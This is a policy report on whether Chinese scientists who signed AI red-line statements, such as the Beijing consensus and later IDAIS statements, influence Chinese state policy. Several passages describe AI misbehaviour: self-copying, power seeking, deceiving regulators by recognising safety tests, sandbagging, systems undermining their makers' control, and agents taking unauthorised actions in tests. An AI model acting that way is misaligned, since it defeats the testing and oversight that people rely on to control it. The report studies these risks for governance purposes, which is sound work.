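# Chinese scientists' endorsement of AI red lines and their influence on state policy

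## The question, and how AI policy is made in China

Since October 2023, several of China's best-known computer scientists and technology-policy scholars have signed international statements calling for limits on advanced AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, some of them joined Western colleagues in listing five things that no AI system should ever do. In October 2025, Chinese academics also signed a call, organised by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The best-known signatory is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The Chinese government takes a different view of the pace of development. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation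 and vicious competition" served nobody's interests, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

People who propose an international halt to advanced AI often cite the Chinese signatures as a sign that China might agree to one. If the signatories have little influence on policy, the signatures show only what a few dozen academics think, and supporters of a halt would need other ways to persuade the Chinese government to join a treaty.

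Western observers disagree about how far China shares their concerns about AI safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, quoted the line as an example of a partly imagined convergence.

### Four terms and one ambiguous word

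Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never have, whatever the benefit, such as copying itself without human approval. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

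Some limits on AI restrict developers much more than others. A red line against self-copying restricts them little as long as nobody wants to sell a model that copies itself. A prohibition on superintelligence would stop some companies from pursuing the goal they were founded to reach, and a general slowdown would hold back every frontier model, dangerous or not. A government can therefore endorse red lines and refuse a slowdown without contradicting itself, which may explain part of the puzzle.

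Official Chinese texts can be hard to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. A foreign reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated Party document may think of a system escaping human control, while the drafters may have meant hacking, leaked data or forbidden political content. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't settle the meaning (*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, 2024). The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. Senior leaders have said for years that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan took them to mean national security and sovereign control over the technology, which is different from an engineer's ability to switch a model off.

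The decision issued by the Third Plenum in July 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Party leaders use this meeting, held about every five years, to set the direction of economic and social policy. Sheehan inferred from the clause's position that it referred to large-scale threats to the public. It appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while the decision deals with AI-generated content in another section. But the official explainer that followed mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, and only a later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, mentioned the controllability of large models. Even a careful reader could not tell which risks the leadership had in mind.

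The political meaning comes first in the technical standards. The China Media Project examined standards for generative AI that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. They require developers to guard against 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Ten companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to these standards, as did two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan. These companies and scientists therefore work on both meanings of *anquan*, and the word in a document's title doesn't show that the document addresses loss of control, for which a passage that names the risk is better evidence.

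### Who decides

The Communist Party stands above the government. Its general secretary, Xi Jinping, leads the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials. The larger Central Committee issues the Party's most authoritative policy documents. The State Council, roughly a cabinet, directs the government's ministries. Its 2017 AI plan set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. The National People's Congress passes laws. In June 2023 the State Council announced preparations for a comprehensive AI law, but according to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy since 2017, China then postponed the law and kept adjusting its narrower rules.

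Those narrower rules come from the next level down, where several bodies compete:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has drafted most of the binding AI rules. It belongs to the Party and the government at once, and its original business is control of online content. In September 2026 it also issued an updated framework of guidance on AI risks which, according to Mint, stresses the need to watch for technology that outruns human control.
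- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and oversees the technology industry. It supervises an influential think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whose experts have worked closely with CAC.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work on the 2017 plan and set up expert committees on AI ethics.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in talks with other states. It met American officials in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks stalled: by the Carnegie Endowment's account the Americans had brought technical specialists to discuss safety, and the Chinese delegation had other priorities.
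- The Ministry of State Security runs civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence. Its minister published an essay in September 2026 on six principal risks of AI, one of them a threat to the security of the political regime, as noted by Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

The ranking among these bodies shifts, and the order of signatures on a regulation is a rough measure of it. When CAC issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed second, ahead of five other bodies. The Carnegie Endowment reads this as a sign that economic recovery had become a higher priority relative to control. The science ministry had signed neither of the first two binding AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media. This matters for the scientists who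 endorsed the red lines, because any who advise the science ministry are advising a body that did not sign those two regulations.

### How an idea becomes a rule

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the process. Sheehan starts with a finished regulation and traces its terms and requirements back to where each first appeared. He arranges the results in a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is events in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT, that create a problem. The second is Xi's priorities and Party ideology, which determine how officials understand the problem and which answers they will consider. The third is what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", where scholars, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions. In the fourth, the Party and state bureaucracies write the rule and bargain over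 it. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan found that most of the activity on AI had taken place in the last two.

Xi plays a smaller part in AI policy than outsiders tend to assume. As of 2023, Sheehan had found no sign that Xi managed the AI regulations in detail, the way he managed the campaign against private tutoring. Xi set a direction, and nobody would propose a measure that contradicted his expressed wishes. Within those limits, the debate on AI was unusually open, perhaps because the questions were technical and too new for any ministry to have spent decades defending a position on them.

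CAC needs outside help because it knows how to police content but has fewer specialists in AI engineering and law. According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a CAC bureau preparing a regulation may consult more than a hundred experts through informal talks, workshops and commissioned reports, and it sometimes asks outsiders to write passages. The draft then goes to CAC's other bureaus, followed by other ministries. CAC publishes it for comment, revises it, and sends it to the ministries again before issuing the final version.

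Three cases show what outsiders can achieve in this way. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation, based on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists, into food-delivery workers whose apps set such tight schedules that they ran red lights to keep up. Public anger followed. CAC had conceived its regulation on recommendation algorithms to control the spread of news, but the published version also included a provision protecting workers whose hours and pay are set by an algorithm. Advisers who helped draft the regulation told Sheehan that the article was the reason for the provision. An engineering manager at one delivery company told him that adjusting the algorithm had become a top priority there.

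The second case began in 2020, when the Party leadership wanted rules on "deepfakes". That May, the research institute of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, published a report proposing a more neutral term, "deep synthesis", which had never appeared in Chinese state media. CAC used the term in the title of its draft regulation in January 2022, though how it got there remains unknown. Tencent may have regretted this, because its report had also applied the term to many harmless uses of AI, and the regulation came to cover those as well.

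The third case is the rules on generative AI. CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which no builder of a large language model can do. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, while the search company Baidu and others lobbied in private. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the final version of July 2023 reflected many of the experts' suggestions.

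These cases are good evidence that Chinese experts can change rules, but weaker evidence that they can restrain frontier AI. The sociologists added a concern to a regulation the Party already wanted, Tencent changed a regulation's vocabulary, and the critics of 2023 asked for lighter duties when the leadership was anxious to catch up with the United States. None of them asked the state to give up a technology it was trying to obtain. The model is also somewhat out of date. In April 2025 Xi presided over a Politburo session on AI and warned of unprecedented risks and challenges, according to the Carnegie Endowment history. Greater interest at the top may leave experts less room in the lower layers, though it would also make a single persuasive adviser more influential.

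### The channels open to academics

Technology executives dominate the public debate about AI policy in the United States. Sheehan observes that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to do so, and that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. Chinese scholars have five main ways to bring their views on AI risk to officials.

Scholars' most visible channel of influence on policy is a seat on an advisory committee. The science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms in 2021 that called for keeping AI under human control. Such norms are soft law, issued in a ministry's name but not legally binding. Scholars can also send the leadership internal reports, which universities and think tanks write regularly. A senior leader's handwritten comment on one can prompt a ministry to act, but the reports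 are confidential, and outsiders seldom learn which ones were read.

Very few academics address China's leaders in person. The Politburo holds "collective study sessions" at which a specialist lectures, and Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, has led one on AI. An invitation shows that the leaders trust the speaker to explain a topic, but not what they concluded from the lecture.

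The other two channels involve writing the rules themselves. CAC sometimes forms an expert group to draft a regulation. Membership is not always public, though some scholars advertise theirs. Standards committees then turn broad duties into tests that a company can pass or fail. The most important committee for AI is TC260, a cybersecurity standards body associated with CAC, which wrote the detailed security requirements for generative AI after the 2023 rules. A scientist who wanted Chinese regulation to include a test for self-copying would probably achieve more on such a committee than by addressing the Politburo, provided that someone more senior had already decided to have such a test.

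### What would count as influence

This report distinguishes three levels of influence. Access means officials listen to a scientist, as CAC does with the hundred experts it consults on a regulation. Uptake means the scientist's ideas appear in official texts, as Tencent's term "deep synthesis" did. Decision means the state does something it would not otherwise have done. The sociologists who studied delivery work reached this level, because the state gave large companies a duty unrelated to CAC's own concerns.

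Access is the easiest level to document, because committees and conferences publish names, but it is the weakest evidence of influence. Showing that scientists changed a decision requires knowing what the state would have done anyway, which nobody can observe. The best substitute is testimony from people involved in the drafting, such as Sheehan obtained from the drafting advisers, but it is rare. Most drafting takes place behind closed doors, so a scientist could have had an effect without leaving a trace, but the lack of a trace is no reason to assume one.

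Even when scientists and officials agree, there are at least three explanations in which the scientists changed nothing.

Selection could explain why scientists' views match state policy, because ministries choose their advisers and can promote scientists whose views already suit them. A signatory would then hold high office because they agreed with the state, and the state would have adopted its cautious language without them. To rule this out, one would look for a case where a scientist held a position before the ministry did, preferably against the ministry's line at the time, and the ministry later moved toward it.

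The scientists and the government may also have been responding to the same events. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and over the following year both said more about the dangers of advanced AI. Each could have been reacting to ChatGPT and to the foreign debate about AI. The government also had diplomatic reasons to join that debate. Sheehan pointed out that signing the declaration of the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023 placed no new requirements on China and kept it in the international discussions. Dates alone cannot distinguish influence from parallel reaction, but distinctive wording can if it passes from a scientists' statement into an official text and has no likelier foreign source.

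A signature on a statement about AI red lines may show only that signing was permitted. Chinese academics at state universities do not sign international appeals on sensitive subjects lightly, and on some subjects, such as Taiwan, the bounds of discussion are very narrow. AI risk has been a freer subject. A signature would then show that the topic is not taboo, but it would not commit any official to anything. Evidence against this reading would be a restriction on frontier AI that the signatories had asked for first and that the state adopted despite some disadvantage to itself.

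## The Beijing consensus and the other statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days at a time to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Each meeting ends with a signed statement. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, started the series in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The participants had issued five statements by the summer of 2026. The best known is the Beijing consensus of March 2024 (unrelated to the economic doctrine of the same name), which lists five red lines. The demands changed from one meeting to the next, and the latest statement doesn't mention red lines.

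### Organisers and hosts

The American non-profit FAR.AI organised the first meeting. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI, 2023) names two partners: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which is Russell's research group at Berkeley, and Britain's Ditchley Foundation. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has run the later meetings with a different partner each time. The table follows IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* for the first four meetings and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) for the fifth.

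| Meeting | Date | Hosts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Extreme risks and how to regulate them |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness and safety assurance |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and misalignment |
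| London | April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The organisers list 19 signatories for the first meeting, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. Western organisations have convened all the meetings, although Chinese institutions hosted two and Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute. A Chinese signature therefore shows agreement with a joint text, but not that the Chinese side proposed the wording.

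Accounts differ on where the first dialogue was held. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places it at Bletchley Park, but the organisers datelined their press release Ditchley Park and call the meeting IDAIS-Oxford. The confusion probably arose because the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley on 1 November 2023, the day after the date on the press release, and some of the Chinese signatories attended both meetings.

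### Ditchley Park: red lines without a list

The Ditchley signatories asked governments to define red lines but proposed none themselves. In their statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces in English and Chinese, they called for any system that crosses a red line to be terminated immediately, along with all its copies, and for governments to maintain the ability to do this together. They also wanted mandatory registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies. Governments would monitor large data centres, and independent auditors would inspect frontier model developers.

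Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. In the English version, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that a system is safe, but the stricter Chinese version requires them to prove it to obtain regulators' approval, which amounts to a licensing system. Russell also took the strict view in English, saying that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

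### The five red lines

At the Beijing meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024, the participants agreed on a statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials on the second. Its English title is *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* points out that the Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus". The Chinese title uses the word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", and does not mention red lines, so a Chinese official who saw only the title would not learn that the statement proposes prohibitions.

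IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" from misuse and loss of control. It recalls that scientists and governments worked together during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe. The signatories described the red lines as a means of international coordination, called the list incomplete and promised to extend it at later meetings.

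**Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems with similar or greater abilities. Read literally, the clause prohibits an ability, so a developer would breach it by building a model that could copy itself, even if the model never did. Human approval alone would not prevent a breach, because the clause also requires human assistance. A tester could check for self-copying by putting a model on an isolated network, giving it access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to a second computer, and seeing whether it gets a working copy running there. Self-improvement is much harder to test. Engineers already use AI tools to write the software that trains new models, and the signatories didn't specify how much of that work a person must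 do for it to count as assistance.

**Power seeking.** No AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This clause restricts conduct, so a system could have the ability to gain power as long as it didn't use it. The clause would presumably cover an AI agent that kept passwords it no longer needed, rented computers nobody had asked for or persuaded its user to give it wider permissions. Investigators could use the agent's logs to compare the access and resources it acquired with those its task required, but someone would still have to decide what those were. A trading program that makes large profits for its owner also gains resources, and a regulator couldn't tell from the word "unduly" where the limit lies.

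**Assisting weapon development.** AI systems should not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers can measure the increase in ability with an uplift study. They give one group an AI model and another only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. The results depend on whom they recruit, because a model that greatly helps a beginner may be useless to a government laboratory. The clause doesn't specify which kind of actor it covers or how much help is substantial. The two conventions bind states, so a regulator would have to translate the duties they impose into rules for software.

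**Cyberattacks.** An AI system must not be able to "autonomously execute" cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. Testers can build a copy of a company's network and see whether a model breaks in and takes control without human help. They would have to estimate the financial loss because the attack is simulated, and the signatories did not specify how large a loss counts as serious. It is also unclear whether an attack counts as autonomous if a criminal chooses the target and the model does everything else.

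**Deception.** An AI system must not be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how able or likely it is to cross the other four lines. The clause doesn't cover ordinary falsehoods told to users. It is meant to protect safety tests, because reassuring results would be worthless if a model could recognise a test and hide its abilities. Researchers can investigate this problem in two ways, though neither can prove that a model is honest. They can compare a model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in settings that look real, or train a model to underperform on purpose and see whether auditors who haven't been told notice.

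### What the Beijing signatories asked of governments and developers

The signatories wanted governments to "immediately" start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would show each government who was building the most advanced systems on its territory and help it stop dangerous ones from spreading or running. The signatories dropped the shutdown procedure in the Ditchley statement, and the goal of stopping dangerous systems from running is the closest the Beijing text comes to it.

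The enforcement plan is tougher than the registration scheme. Countries would adopt common requirements, an international audit would check their regulations, and any country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. A large trading nation such as China or the United States would risk heavy losses if it refused. But the statement sets no numerical threshold for registration and does not specify who would carry out the audit.

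Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, using rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Usually, a regulator must show that a product is dangerous. Moving the burden of proof to developers matters most where the evidence is uncertain.

The statement also calls on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, as the Ditchley statement had. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed both statements. But later in March 2024 he said at a roundtable that safety and security should receive at least 10 or 15 percent, according to Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. He compared AI with the nuclear industry, where he said makers of power-plant equipment spend 95 percent of their research budgets on safety.

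The head of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI and an executive of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also signed in Beijing. Concordia AI noted that neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of frontier AI, and that the statement did not commit their companies to any concrete measures.

### Venice and Shanghai

Participants at the September 2024 meeting in Venice, which the Berggruen Institute think tank co-hosted, worked on how to prevent breaches of the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). They added no new red lines. The resulting IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is mostly about institutions.

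Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of precautions, including incident reports and "tripwires". The signatories also asked states to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over the technology.

The safety assurance framework made the red lines easier to apply. It introduced early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. A developer whose model stayed below these thresholds would need to do only limited testing. Above them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. A state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued.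 Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that could shut down a model operating outside its intended setting. This partly restored the shutdown demand, but in far fewer circumstances.

The Venice signatories also proposed research on verification, to let states check each other's claims about their AI systems. Possible methods included audits and mechanisms built into AI chips. This addressed a gap in the Beijing plan, since a government has little reason to accept limits if it cannot tell whether its rival is keeping to them.

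Two versions of the Venice statement set different targets for safety funding. In the passage Gardels quoted, independent safety funds would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development. The statement IDAIS issued sets the target at only "a significant fraction" of global spending. It is not clear which wording came first, but the published version omits the only number in the earlier demands.

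The Shanghai statement of July 2025 concerns misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Earlier statements had treated loss of control mainly as a future danger, but the Shanghai signatories wrote, with examples, that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) singled out this change and found that much of the rest echoed earlier statements. Concordia's chief executive signed the statement, so the organisation is not a neutral judge of its importance, but the shift from future to present danger is clear from the wording.

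The signatories demanded that developers assure safety through testing and monitoring, that the world adopt verifiable red lines with an international body to coordinate them, and that researchers develop systems that are safe by design. The new red lines would govern behaviour, which the organisers summarised as "actions AI must never take", whereas three of the five clauses in the Beijing consensus had prohibited abilities. Under a behavioural rule, a company could lawfully build a model able to copy itself, provided the model didn't do so without permission. Such a rule is easier to accept and check, but a breach can be detected only after the model has taken the prohibited action.

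### London: from restraining systems to preventing misuse

The participants met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from the institute Zhang Ya-Qin founded, gives the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories predicted that within a year non-state actors with very few resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. They considered some damage likely whatever governments did, and expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

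To counter cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids, test frontier models themselves and share information about threats across borders. They wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to new models, so that weaknesses could be fixed before wider release, and to verify the identity of people using the most dangerous capabilities. On biology, they asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, access limited to vetted researchers and the removal of dangerous knowledge from training data. They addressed the United States and China in particular.

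The London statement shifts the emphasis from restraining AI systems to preventing misuse. Paris Peace Forum (2026) describes misuse as a person directing a model's capabilities toward unauthorised ends, and looks to AI safety research for defences against it. The London signatories therefore stayed within the field of AI safety, but almost every measure they proposed is meant to stop people from doing harm with AI. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

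The change from Beijing to London is clearest in the treatment of cyberattacks. Under the Beijing wording, no model should be able to carry out serious attacks on its own. The London signatories accepted that models with advanced attack capabilities would exist and asked who should be allowed to use them. One practical reason is that defenders need the same skill at finding software weaknesses as attackers.

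One measure in the London statement would still restrain developers directly. The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, under a "legal compact" and not just voluntary promises. Delay matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, both spoke in favour of open-source AI in March 2024. A binding delay would therefore limit a practice that some of the Chinese participants value.

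The Chinese translation, which the institute labels official, is not always exact. Where the English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The demands on governments and developers are much the same in both versions, but the Chinese text is the better starting point for tracing a phrase or figure into Chinese policy documents.

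Governments found the subject of the London statement easier to endorse. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned of AI-enabled hacking and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*. Their warning makes the scientists' prediction look less extreme, but it also means that similar language in a Chinese official text would be weak evidence of the scientists' influence. A mention of self-copying or the deception of regulators would be stronger evidence.

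### Can anyone enforce the red lines?

Critics have called the statements vague. Futurism wrote that the Venice text said a lot about what should be done but was "relatively vague on what these exact risks are". This is only partly fair, because the Venice signatories referred to the Beijing list for the dangers they had in mind. The criticism applies better to the list itself, which uses words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". The Beijing signatories had anticipated the problem and asked for methods to "operationalize" the red lines before systems came near them, so they regarded the list as a starting point for regulators.

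Chinese researchers have since done some of that work. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators in seven areas, and a companion report tested 18 models against them, according to Concordia AI. Five of the areas cover four of the five Beijing clauses: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, autonomous AI research, and deception. The other two, manipulation and collusion between AI systems, go beyond the Beijing list. The remaining Beijing clause, on power seeking, has no area of its own, perhaps because it is the hardest to turn into a test.

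Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice statements, raised a different objection in his slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*. He labelled risk prevention "passive" and contrasted it with actively building a good relationship between people and machines. On that view, even precise red lines would be too little. But his view doesn't help a regulator decide whether to approve a particular model.

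Of the behaviors covered by the five red lines, self-copying is the easiest to enforce a rule against, since a model either gets a copy running or fails to. Weapons development and cyberattacks are the next easiest, because tests exist and governments would mainly have to agree on thresholds. Rules on self-improvement and deception need better methods of measurement. A rule against power seeking would first need a definition of the term.

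Systems released since the Beijing meeting have come closer to crossing most of the red lines, most clearly the one on cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. The Paris Peace Forum cites an estimate that a measure of AI cyber capability was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026, compared with every eight months in an estimate from late 2025. In London the signatories wrote that some frontier systems could execute operations that once took specialists weeks. If they were right, those systems had crossed the 2024 red line on cyberattacks or come very close to it.

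The same clause misses some conduct that would worry a regulator. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written for a Tsinghua research centre, Dong discussed British tests in 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. The tests caused no known harm, but Dong thought they showed how hard it is to keep capable systems under control. An agent that exceeds its instructions without causing serious losses has not clearly crossed the cyber line. It might have crossed the line on power seeking, but it is unclear what that line covers.

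The evidence on weapons is mixed. The London signatories cited controlled studies in which AI helped people write virology procedures substantially more than the internet alone did. By mid-2025, models could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. Writing a procedure is a long way from designing a weapon. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, several companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, and a developer who cannot rule out a breach has not met it. Whether a regulator should approve such a model would then depend on how well the restrictions work, and the London signatories called current safeguards fragile and easy to bypass.

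On deception, the Shanghai examples show that some systems undermine their makers' controls, but they don't establish that any system does so "consistently", as the Beijing wording requires. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarised a finding that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use. This makes the question harder to settle. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could also cross any of the other lines without its developer finding out, so enforcing the other four prohibitions would depend on enforcing the one on deception.

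## Who signed the appeals on extinction, red lines and superintelligence

Chinese scientists have also signed five appeals that IDAIS did not organise. The earliest, in March 2023, was for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and the latest, in October 2025, was for a prohibition on superintelligence. Only a handful of well-known Chinese people signed each appeal, and many of them signed several.

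### A pause, a sentence and a plan

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Zeng Yi signed it, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for Chinese support.

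Most of the people surveyed by Zeng's own research centre did not share his view. In the days after the letter appeared, the centre asked 566 people in China about the letter's demand in an anonymous online questionnaire. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), 27.39 percent supported a pause of at least six months. The respondents were not representative of the country, since 85 percent had already used or tried products built on large models.

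The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) declared in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no particular measure, so the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could sign without changing anything they did. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese experts among the more than 370 initial signatories: Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi. The Center's list also includes Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

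"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", an article published in *Science* in May 2024, went into far more detail. Yoshua Bengio was the first of its 25 authors, four of whom worked in China: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. Like the Beijing signatories, the co-authors asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They also called on governments to adopt rules that tighten automatically as models reach given levels of capability, and to be ready to license the most capable systems or halt their development. A halt would depend on what a model could do, whereas the pause letter had asked for one immediately. Co-authors are also responsible for an article's wording, unlike people who add their names to an open letter.

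### The Global Call and its deadline

The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. In their press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), they argued that separate national rules cannot manage a technology that crosses borders. The signatories urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

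The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not settle which lines to draw. Its website gives examples, but the organisers say the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing any in particular. One example, a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, closely follows the Beijing consensus. Another, a ban on systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them, resembles what the signatories wanted at Ditchley Park. Other examples limit how people may use AI. They include a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, a principle that the organisers note all 193 UNESCO members adopted in 2021. Even so, few Chinese professors would want to press their own government on that ban, and they can sign the call without doing so because it does not commit them to any particular line.

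Nine experts working in China were among the initial signatories. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi appear on the campaign's front page. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* adds Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI; Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai, the newer name of Zhipu AI; Zhan Xianyuan and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua; and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI. The Beijing Academy, Z.ai and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where Zeng is dean, also signed as organisations. An institution cannot easily dismiss its signature as one person's private opinion. The front page also lists Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. The Chinese signatories either accepted this or had not seen all the names when they signed.

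Under the organisers' own timetable, governments would only be starting to negotiate a treaty when the deadline arrived. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that the outcome document of a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would summarise a fuller set. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would open them.

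In 2026, the organisers reported six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty, but no intergovernmental agreement on red lines. They also named Li Qiang, China's premier, among the leaders who had voiced support for binding international guardrails, though such support falls well short of accepting a list of red lines.

According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, consultations before one of the summer 2026 meetings drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The American representative at the meeting, a White House adviser, stressed adoption and economic growth. Governments had announced no agreement on red lines by early October 2026, and the deadline will almost certainly pass without one.

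### The prohibition on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no threshold for either condition. It is unclear whether the American public could consent on everyone's behalf, or how anyone would establish consent in China.

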